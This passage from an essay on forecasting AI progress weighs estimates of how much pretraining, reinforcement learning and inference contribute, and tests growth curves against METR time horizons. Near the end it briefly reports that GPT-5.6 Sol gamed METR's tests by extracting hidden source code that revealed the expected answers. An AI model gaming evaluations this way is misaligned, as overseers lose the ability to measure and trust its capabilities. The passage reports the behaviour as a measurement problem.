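One of Lewis's examples is the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719 minutes. Starting from a horizon of one minute, the step between these two models is 59% of all the progress up to Opus 4.6 if progress is counted in minutes, but 14% if it is counted in doublings. Whatever drove that step could therefore look like the main source of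 progress or a modest one, depending on the unit.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models on a single scale using their scores on about 50 benchmarks, and distances on that scale depend on an assumed curve relating capability to scores. Lewis accepts that other reasonable curves would leave the broad picture much the same, but they could change the size of individual steps.

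The mix of benchmarks has also changed. Many of those added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of models trained with RL. Lewis suspects this explains some of the index's acceleration around 2024, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. If he is right, RL's share of measured progress would rise partly because researchers chose tests that suit it.

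Effective compute is another possible scale, but it requires an estimate of how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates differ widely. The table gives efficiency's share of the growth in effective compute, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6× | 25% |
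| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 44% |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16× to 60× | 67% to 75% |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach held data and model size fixed. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, included post-training and looked only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. MIRI's approach measures how quickly others can catch up with a known result, which may be much faster than the leading developers advance. Even within a single approach, relaxing some assumptions can change an estimate by close to a factor of ten, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

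A forecaster tracking RL's share of capability gains would have to choose the tests, the scale, the baseline and the rule for attributing gains in advance and keep them for years. Training compute requires fewer such decisions because a FLOP is the same unit every year. A forecast of compute shares would show where developers put their resources, but not how much capability they get in return.

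## What has been measured about pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Reasoning models combine more RL with far longer answers. Outside researchers have tried to separate the two effects by comparing a reasoning model with the model it was probably built from. Two of the best-known attempts compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's first reasoning model. RL's estimated share of the gain was about half in one and as little as 8% in the other.

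### An even split

In August 2025 Ho and Berg published the first of these estimates, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They asked how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score, and called the answer the *compute-equivalent gain*. To calculate it, they took three steps:

1. Fit an S-curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores across one developer's models.
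2. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that by the compute that went into the older model.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. For the Claude pair, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models that Ho and Berg studied probably used less than 20% more training compute than the older models.

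Because users can turn off Claude 3.7's extended thinking, Ho and Berg could roughly split the total gain between RL and inference. They credited RL with the gain that remained when thinking was off, and inference with the extra gain when it was on. The two factors were about equal, and they multiply, so a tenfold total gain would be about 3.2-fold from each.

They had serious doubts about this split. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so some of the half credited to RL came from inference. They also had to assume that Claude 3.7 was Claude 3.5 plus reasoning training, because Anthropic had described it only as an "upgraded version". A developer's later models also use better algorithms as well as more compute. A curve that ignores the better algorithms overstates the effect of compute, so the estimated gain from reasoning may be too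 low.

### Ord's split

Two months later, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, who also wrote *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different answer. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, again treated Claude 3.5 as the base model for Claude 3.7. His method has four steps:

1. Plot Claude 3.7's benchmark scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, with one point for each thinking budget.
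2. Draw a straight line through the points.
3. Measure how far Claude 3.5's score falls below the line at Claude 3.5's own token count. This gap is the "RL boost", the gain that needs no extra tokens.
4. Credit inference with the rest of the gain, which comes from moving up the line to longer answers.

The table's results are in percentage points. MATH level 5 consists of high-school competition problems, and the mock AIME is a practice version of a harder mathematics contest.

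| Benchmark | RL boost | Gain from inference | Inference's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the inference gain required answers up to 30 times as long. A straight line on this graph means that every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points, here about 19. That can't hold everywhere, since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Claude 3.5 was close to the bottom of the scale on the mock AIME, where an S-curve would flatten out, which would make the estimated RL boost larger. Ord acknowledged that the straight line inflates the 92% figure, but found that inference still contributed much more than RL when he used S-curves.

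The assumption about the base model is less of a problem for his conclusion. If Anthropic also improved the base model before adding RL, his method counts that improvement as part of the RL boost, so RL contributed even less than he estimated.

Much of the disagreement between the two analyses comes from the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 writes with thinking off. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, using two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. With the RL boost, that puts Claude 3.7 without thinking 12 to 15 points above Claude 3.5, which is 34% to 44% of the total gain. That is not far from Ho and Berg's figure of one half, although they measured the gain on a different scale.

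Ord's split also depends on counting RL first. Claude 3.5 had not learned to use very long chains of reasoning, so giving it 30 times as many tokens might have achieved little. On the extreme assumption that it would have achieved nothing, RL's Shapley value is 59% of the gain on MATH level 5, 69% on GPQA Diamond and 54% on the mock AIME. Ord does not dispute that RL made the longer reasoning possible. His 82% is best read as the part of the gain that users have to pay for again with every question, not as the part that would have survived without RL.

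*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* shows the same dependence in a more controlled setting. The researchers pretrained small language models on records of human chess games and then used RL to teach them to solve chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. RL greatly improved a model's chance of solving a puzzle on a single attempt. But when each model had 16 attempts and any success counted, RL hardly helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. The measured benefit of RL therefore depends on how many attempts the comparison allows. In practice, though, a correct answer among 16 attempts helps only if something can pick it out.

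### What ten times more RL buys

The Claude comparison covers only the first step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 preprint, Ord examined the effect of OpenAI adding more RL. He concluded that it takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

The estimate starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on the AIME, and both cover roughly a 100-fold increase in compute. As inference compute increased, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. As RL compute increased, it rose from about 33% to 66%, a slope that Ord took to be half as steep. In the middle of the range, his rule amounts to

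$$S = S_0 + a\log_{10} I + \frac{a}{2}\log_{10} R$$

where $S$ is the score, $I$ is the compute per answer, $R$ is the RL compute and $a$ is about 30 points. Gaining 60 points takes two tenfold increases in inference or four in RL.

Ord checked this against later models. On a graph from the launch of o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%, close to the predicted rise of 60 points. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. That also fits the rule, under which a tenfold increase in RL is worth a 3.2-fold increase in inference. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. This is weaker evidence because it fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, which Ord assumed.

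To include pretraining, Ord cited two earlier estimates, by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, that a 100-fold increase in training compute is equivalent to about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Together with his own rule, these estimates make it possible to convert between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute.

| Driver | Increase needed for the same gain | Value of a tenfold increase (pretraining = 1) |
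|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100× | 1 |
| Inference | 1,000× | 2/3 |
| RL | 1,000,000× | 1/3 |

At these rates, matching one GPT generation's worth of pretraining would take a millionfold increase in RL, which Ord judged infeasible from its 2025 level. He expected perhaps another jump or two from scaling RL by 10 or 100 times. After that, RL would no longer be a small part of the training budget, and most gains would have to come from inference.

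Substitution forecasts lack these rates, which would let forecasters convert records of compute into shares of progress. At these rates, if a developer doubled its pretraining compute in a year, tripled its inference compute per answer and increased its RL compute tenfold, pretraining would contribute 32% of the improvement, inference 33% and RL 35%.

But these rates are uncertain. The scores Ord quotes from the o1 graphs imply that RL needs 3.6 tenfold increases rather than 4 to gain 60 points, which is a factor of about 4,300 rather than 10,000. Models also tend to write longer answers as RL proceeds, so some of the improvement on an RL graph may come from inference. And in the chess experiments, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. If that is also true of large models, no single exchange rate between pretraining and RL can hold for long.

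### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of Ord's argument. It accepts that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, more inference is often a cheaper way to improve than more RL, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But RL has also enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference would have let them do before, including many in METR's tests, so Ord's rate of exchange between RL and inference is meaningless for those tasks.

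Epoch AI's more specific objection is that the evidence on RL is limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its original o1 graphs, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the RL algorithm. In one study, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, scaling RL would be as effective as scaling inference, and the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would fall to 100-fold. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o3, largely because of better and more varied tasks. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL early on, when it was still a small fraction of the training cost.

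The other part of the reply is that inference, a recurring cost, gets cheaper. According to Epoch, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the token count did. It fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

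The cost can fall as smaller models learn from the reasoning of larger ones, newer models reason more concisely, and chips get cheaper. Epoch warns that the trend may slow, and that small models trained on larger models' reasoning do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

Falling costs show that a split can go out of date quickly, though they don't refute Ord's split for Claude 3.7, since that model did need the extra tokens. If a later model reaches the same score with an eighth of the tokens, some of the improvement that came from inference now comes from training. A forecaster who compared that later model with Claude 3.5 would attribute a smaller share of the same improvement to inference.

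### Longer answers or longer tasks

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that models now use more tokens partly because they take on bigger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Redwood would therefore measure a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work, and use the term "inference scaling" only when that fraction rises.

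In this invented example, a person charges $100 an hour.

| | Length of task for a person | Person's cost | Model's cost | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model, same fraction | 4 hours | $400 | $20 | 5% |
| New model, higher fraction | 4 hours | $400 | $80 | 20% |

In the second row, the cost has quadrupled, but the developer could repeat the improvement many times without the model costing more than a person. In the third row, two more such steps would raise the model's cost to more than three times the person's. Only the third row involves inference scaling in Redwood's sense.

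The distinction doesn't change Ord's result for the Claude models, because both models answered the same questions. It matters more for progress since then, particularly on METR's time horizon, where improvement means completing longer tasks. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was like the second row, with exceptions such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but this is a judgment, and the graphs in its post use made-up data. One reader proposed checking whether inference costs have been doubling faster than the time horizon, which would mean the fraction is rising.

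### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead looked for a change in the overall pace of progress, using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. The curves included a single straight line, two straight lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), an exponential, and a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date.

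The two separate lines predicted best across the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, which are conditions that developers have not emphasised in RL. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. Still, the contrast fits other signs that the gains were uneven. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked, and little on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The three measures on which progress sped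 up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make RL easiest.

This is good evidence that progress on those measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but it can't show which driver caused the speedup. Epoch AI notes that more RL, more inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens all came within the same few months. Models on the reasoning line had all three and those on the other line had little of any, so the difference between the lines measures their combined effect. It may also include improvements to data and pretraining, if developers saved their best work for reasoning models.

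Even the date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimated that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, it found a 40% speed-up from October 2024. The April date is about five months before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, which is too early for reasoning models to have caused the change. Either the estimated date is wrong or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

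### What is known about pretraining

The evidence on pretraining mostly comes from studies that leave out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues provide the closest thing to a series of shares. They estimated that training compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B on MMLU-Pro and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, released about 19 months later. (These are shares of each model's performance, whereas the 116% in the previous section was a share of the improvement between them.)

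Compute's share rose from 77% to 88%, an increase of 0.78 in log odds, and at that rate it would reach 95% in early 2027. But in the same study, the share on MATH level 5 fell slightly, from 75% to 73%. When the ten omitted reasoning models were included, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Extrapolating from 77% and 88% would therefore have predicted that scale would become more dominant, just as the shift to reasoning models was under way.

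Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how high a model can score for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated a boundary near the top of the range of scores and tested whether it still held for later models. It held well on four of the six, with an error below 2%, but later models kept exceeding it in mathematical reasoning.

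A stable boundary suggests that newer post-training did not raise the best scores much at a given level of pretraining compute, while a rising boundary suggests that it did, although better pretraining data could have the same effect. Like the WeirdML result, this one casts doubt on assigning RL a single share of progress across all of AI. RL might be the main driver in mathematics while pretraining remains the main driver elsewhere.

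OpenAI's models would provide a cleaner test if o1, o3 and GPT-5 shared a base model, as Kourabi and Patel reported. But Ho and Berg thought it very possible that o3 was based on GPT-4.1, in which case pretraining would account for some of the improvement.

### The numbers available for a forecast

Very little of this evidence measures the same share in the same way at more than one date.

| Source | Share measured | Dates |
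|---|---|---|
| Ho and Berg | RL: about 50% of the reasoning gain | One |
| Ord | RL: 8% to 37% of the reasoning gain | One |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute: 77%, then 88% of performance | Two, without reasoning models |
| Epoch AI | None, only the change in pace | None |

The estimates of RL's share relative to inference cover only one date, because both compare the same two Claude models. They range from 8% to 50%, a difference of 2.4 in log odds, the scale on which a logistic curve is a straight line. If RL's odds doubled every year, its share would take three and a half years to rise from 8% to 50%. Disagreement about the starting point could therefore hide any trend over a year or two.

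A second date would require comparing two generations of reasoning models that share a base model and differ mainly in how much RL they received. Ord called this comparison the most important next step. Outsiders can compare public models, but those also differ in data and other training, which inflates the apparent gain from RL. The leading developers could easily do the analysis with their own records, but they keep most of these confidential.

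## Whether the drivers compete or depend on one another

Even perfectly measured shares would follow a logistic curve only if the drivers compete as rival products do. The drivers must serve the same need, a unit of one must replace a unit of another, and the newer driver's growth advantage must stay constant. Each condition is partly true of pretraining, RL and inference.

### The three premises

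Pretraining, RL and inference serve the same need, because a developer who wants a higher score can pay for any of them, and a user who gets the right answer has little reason to care how. But unlike detergent, which works without soap, RL has to start from a pretrained model. Inference scaling depends in turn on RL, because RL trained models to make use of long reasoning. Ord suggests that this may be RL's most important legacy in language models. Economists call inputs like these *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when there is more of the other.

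Within a fixed budget, RL displaces pretraining, because a chip can't do both at the same time. But early on, RL displaced almost no pretraining. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, so even a tenfold increase in RL added little to the total.

Scaling RL strains the total compute budget once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point. If pretraining compute then stays constant, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by $(1+10)/2$, or 5.5, and a second tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten.

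The displacement premise fits the mobile phones that Jin and colleagues studied much better than it fits pretraining and RL. People who get a new phone usually give up the old one, whereas RL builds on a model's pretraining rather than replacing it.

The returns to RL looked stable from o1 to o3, which suggests a steady advantage. But RL compute grew much faster than pretraining compute mainly because it started so small. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while total training cost at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. The gap in growth rates therefore has to shrink as RL's share rises, which bends Fisher and Pry's straight line.

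### Competition, symbiosis, predator and prey

A wider family of models drops the assumption of rivalry. Utterback and Pistorius (1997), in *Multi-mode interaction among technologies*, questioned the habit of treating every interaction between technologies as competition. They used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists developed for populations that share an environment. Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz (2018), in *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations*, extended the approach to any number of technologies. For a new technology with output $N$ and an old one with output $M$, the equations are

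$$\frac{dN}{dt}=a_nN-b_nN^2+c_{nm}NM$$

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=a_mM-b_mM^2+c_{mn}MN$$

Each $a$ is a technology's growth rate when it is rare and has no rival. Each $b$ measures how much the technology slows itself as it fills its market. The old technology's effect on the new one is $c_{nm}$, and the new one's effect on the old is $c_{mn}$. If both effects are negative, the technologies compete. If both are positive, each helps the other grow, which is called *symbiosis*. If the signs differ, the technology that benefits is the *predator* and the other is the *prey*. Coccia notes that either technology can be the predator.

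The sign strongly affects where the shares end up. In this invented example, $a$ is 1.5 for the new technology and 1 for the old one, and both values of $b$ are 1. Without a rival, the old technology would settle at an output of 1.

| Interaction | $c_{nm}$ | $c_{mn}$ | Final output, new | Final output, old | New technology's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
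| Partial competition | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 80% |
| New technology as predator | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 89% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| Symbiosis | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 53% |

Under symbiosis, the old technology's share falls from 100% to 47% even though its output more than doubles. A forecaster who saw only the shares might think the technology was in decline.

Subtracting one growth rate from the other shows when the Fisher–Pry model applies:

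$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{N}{M}=(a_n-a_m)-(b_n+c_{mn})N+(b_m+c_{nm})M$$

The log odds follow a straight line at every level of output only if $c_{mn}=-b_n$ and $c_{nm}=-b_m$. This is the displacement premise in mathematical form, and it means that each unit of a technology reduces the rival's growth rate by exactly as much as it reduces its own technology's. The condition also holds when neither technology limits itself or the other, in which case all four terms are zero and both outputs grow exponentially. If the technologies help each other, the newcomer's advantage shrinks as it grows, and its share levels off below 100%.

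The kind of interaction can also change. Utterback and colleagues applied the equations to sales from 1964 to 1990 of plywood and a newer panel made from layered strands of wood. The relationship went from symbiosis to predator and prey, then to pure competition. They think many new products probably begin by stimulating the growth of older ones. However, a model with six coefficients, some of which can change over time, can fit a wide range of histories. The plywood case is better evidence that the relationship can change than that other technologies will go through the same stages in the same order.

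RL's history so far looks somewhat similar. It began as an addition that used little compute and made pretrained models more useful, and it started to compete with pretraining for compute as it grew. In that later stage RL resembles a predator, since it still benefits from better pretrained models while drawing on the compute budget used to train them. To estimate the coefficients, a forecaster would need several years of compute records from a leading developer and some reason to think the coefficients would stay constant.

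### When a share of gains is logistic

Even if RL's share of compute follows a logistic curve, its share of the yearly improvement may not. That share is logistic only if RL's odds, $G_R/G_P$, change by a constant percentage each year, where $G_R$ is the year's gain from RL and $G_P$ is the gain from pretraining. Steady percentage growth in the two outputs is enough to ensure this for market shares, but for shares of improvement it also depends on how much each driver gains from additional compute.

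Suppose that returns are logarithmic, as Ord's graphs suggest. If $P$ is pretraining compute, $R$ is RL compute, and $p$ and $r$ are the points that a tenfold increase in each one adds, then

$$S=S_0+p\log_{10}P+r\log_{10}R$$

If pretraining compute grows by a factor $x_P$ in a year and RL compute by a factor $x_R$, RL's odds in that year's gain are

$$\frac{G_R}{G_P}=\frac{r\log_{10}x_R}{p\log_{10}x_P}$$

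The odds depend only on how fast each driver's compute grows, not on the amounts. If both grow at constant rates, the odds and RL's share of gains stay constant. For the odds to double every year while pretraining compute grew at a constant rate, RL compute would have to grow tenfold in the first year, a hundredfold in the second and ten-thousandfold in the third.

### A takeover in compute without one in gains

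Suppose RL starts with 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while pretraining doubles. The ratio of RL to pretraining compute then grows fivefold a year, and RL's share rises from 1% to 50% in $\ln 99/\ln 5$, or 2.9 years. On a graph of compute, this looks like a very fast substitution.

Under Ord's rough exchange rate, one tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth three tenfold increases in RL compute. If RL adds 1 point a year, pretraining adds $3\log_{10}2$, or 0.90. RL therefore provides 53% of the gain in each of the three years, including the first, when it has hardly any of the compute.

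If total training compute can grow at most fourfold a year, about the rate Epoch AI gives for the overall trend, and pretraining keeps doubling, the limit takes effect in the fourth year.

| Year | Growth in RL compute | Growth in total compute | RL's share of compute at year's end | RL's share of the year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 2.1× | 5% | 53% |
| 2 | 10× | 2.4× | 20% | 53% |
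| 3 | 10× | 3.6× | 56% | 53% |
| 4 | 5.6× | 4× | 78% | 45% |
| 5 | 4.6× | 4× | 89% | 42% |
| 6 | 4.2× | 4× | 94% | 41% |

As RL's growth approaches 4× a year, its share of the gain approaches 40%. From year 3 on, RL's share of compute rises while its share of the gain falls, so a forecaster who used compute to measure progress would get the direction of the change wrong. RL is the largest source of improvement from the start, but pretraining overtakes it just as RL becomes the larger part of the compute budget. Overall progress slows by about a fifth.

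A developer with these returns would have little reason to let RL's share climb so high. The next 1% of growth in pretraining compute is worth three times as much as the next 1% in RL, so the best division of a fixed budget gives pretraining 75% and RL 25%. Substitution stops at that split because the two inputs are complements. The scaling law from the chess experiments instead implies that RL's best share keeps rising with the budget. If xAI had reached parity, either its returns to RL were better than Ord's rate implies or it valued something the calculation leaves out, such as shorter answers.

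### Changing the exchange rate

Ord's rate is uncertain, so the table gives RL's share of gains for several rates. Pretraining doubles every year in the first two columns of results, and both drivers grow at the same rate in the last.

| RL increase worth 100× pretraining | RL grows 10× a year | RL grows 4× a year | Equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 77% | 67% | 50% |
| 1,000× | 69% | 57% | 40% |
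| 10,000× | 62% | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000,000× (Ord) | 53% | 40% | 25% |
| 1,000,000,000× | 42% | 31% | 18% |

The exchange rate determines which driver contributes more. If a newer algorithm doubled the slope of RL, as Epoch AI thinks possible, the rate would fall to 1,000×, and RL would remain the larger source of gains even at 4× growth. But in every row, RL's share stays flat while growth is steady and falls when RL slows down, and no fixed exchange rate would make it follow an S-curve.

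A continually changing exchange rate between RL and pretraining could produce an S-curve. If RL's slope doubled every year relative to pretraining's, the odds corresponding to RL's share of the gains would also double every year, and the share would follow a logistic curve exactly. A single doubling only raises the share from 53% to 69%, where it stays. Algorithms that double the effectiveness of each FLOP of RL every year don't produce an S-curve either, because they have the same effect as RL compute growing twentyfold a year instead of tenfold, which gives a constant share of 59%.

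The assumption of logarithmic returns matters more. Suppose each driver's contribution to the score instead rises in proportion to its compute raised to the power 0.1 (an invented figure). The ratio of the yearly gains then grows by 17% a year, and RL's share of gains is logistic. But the takeover time is 27 years for RL's share of gains and 2.7 years for its share of compute, so even in this favourable case, a curve fitted to compute would show RL's share of gains rising ten times too fast.

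Ord thinks the straight lines on OpenAI's graphs are probably the middle of longer S-curves. Near the top of a benchmark, all the drivers add fewer points, and each driver's share of the gains could change in ways that neither formula describes.

### A model with two ceilings

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, built the dependence between drivers into their model. They split an AI system's capability into a base part, which covers pretraining and ordinary post-training, and a reasoning part, and they multiplied the two. Their measure of capability is METR's time horizon, $h$, which they relate to a model's release date, $d$:

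$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,[1+\gamma_2\,r(d)]$$

$$b(d)=\sigma(\delta_1d+\delta_2),\qquad r(d)=\sigma(\theta_1d+\theta_2)$$

Here $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic (sigmoid) curve, and the Greek letters with subscripts are constants to be fitted. For models without reasoning, $r$ is zero. Because the parts multiply, the same reasoning ability adds more to a stronger base. If reasoning triples the time horizon, it adds 20 minutes to a base of 10 minutes and 120 minutes to a base of an hour.

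Base capability and reasoning have separate ceilings, and growth in one doesn't reduce the other. Each grows exponentially at first and slows after its *inflection point*, where it has reached half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version with several evenly spaced sigmoids, their product grows exponentially at first, grows more slowly each time a sigmoid passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last one. On this view, exponential progress lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

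They fitted the model to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and put the inflection points at November 21, 2024 for base capability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. They also fitted a single sigmoid to the overall time horizons, which put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, before they published.

The model comes closer than any of the earlier examples to a logistic handoff in gains. Measure the gains on a logarithmic scale, and suppose that reasoning already multiplies the time horizon many times over. If the inflection points are $d_b$ for base capability and $d_r$ for reasoning, the odds of reasoning's share are approximately

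$$\frac{\theta_1}{\delta_1}\cdot\frac{1+e^{\delta_1(d-d_b)}}{1+e^{\theta_1(d-d_r)}}$$

Between the two dates, the numerator of the second fraction grows almost exponentially while the denominator changes much less, because base capability is nearing its limit. Reasoning's share of gains therefore rises roughly along a logistic curve. After $d_r$, the denominator grows quickly too, and the rise stops or reverses. With the fitted dates, the curve would be a reasonable guide for forecasters for about 18 months.

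### How good the fit is

The single sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures can't show which model is best, because Ge and colleagues fitted the single sigmoid by minimising this error but fitted the two-part model to results on individual tasks, while METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and that they calculated all the errors on the data used for fitting.

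Squared error in the horizon itself also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds more than ten times as much to the total as predicting zero for GPT-4's 4 minutes. The early years, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth, therefore hardly affect the fit.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more basic reason to distrust any fitted ceiling. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so if growth has not yet slowed, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. The Fisher–Pry model has the same problem when part of the market is closed to the new technology. Ge and colleagues would reply that growth has slowed, and *Position*, a later version of their paper, still places the inflection point in the past. They claim only to have shown that exponential forecasts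 are fragile, not to have made a rigorous forecast.

### What later models did

The single sigmoid nevertheless implies a ceiling that can be checked against later results. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be under about 4.6 hours. METR has since changed its set of tasks, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that this raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. On the new scale, the ceiling is roughly 7 hours.

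Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. That is well above the ceiling, but METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives several reasons for caution:

- The choice of tasks alone often makes a result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.
- Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the figure for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes.
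- Other reasonable curves relating task length to success lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%.
- Errors in the estimated task lengths probably inflate the results for the strongest models, perhaps by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction.

The fit can also give strange results near the edge of the task set. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better record on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

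Opus 4.6 alone might therefore be compatible with a 7-hour ceiling, but the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, makes that ceiling harder to believe. METR put it at 16 hours or more, while warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Even an unreliable figure of 16 hours is evidence against a plateau at 7, so the single sigmoid with its June 2025 inflection is probably wrong.

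The results for GPT-5.6 Sol add little evidence to the case. METR (2026) found that the model often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

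The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, but the last point on METR's plot, Mythos Preview, is from May. Through May, the measurements exceeded both projections. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's 3.5 hours on the new scale would have become about 6.4 hours by February 2026, roughly half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The two-part model would need new inflection dates before anyone could test it fairly. If those dates move later whenever progress continues, the model will have the same weakness as the energy forecasts, in which deviations were always expected to disappear soon.

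A multiplicative model also depends on whether equal multiples of the time horizon represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steeply with length outside that range. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though they don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. In Ge and colleagues' equation, either tenfold increase would count as the same contribution from a driver.

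## A substitution forecast for reinforcement learning, worked through and tested

No published study seems to have fitted a substitution curve to the drivers of AI progress. The closest attempts give either dates or shares, but not both. Epoch AI projected dates for reasoning compute, estimating that RL compute would probably catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 if it kept growing tenfold every three to five months, as it did between o1 and o3.

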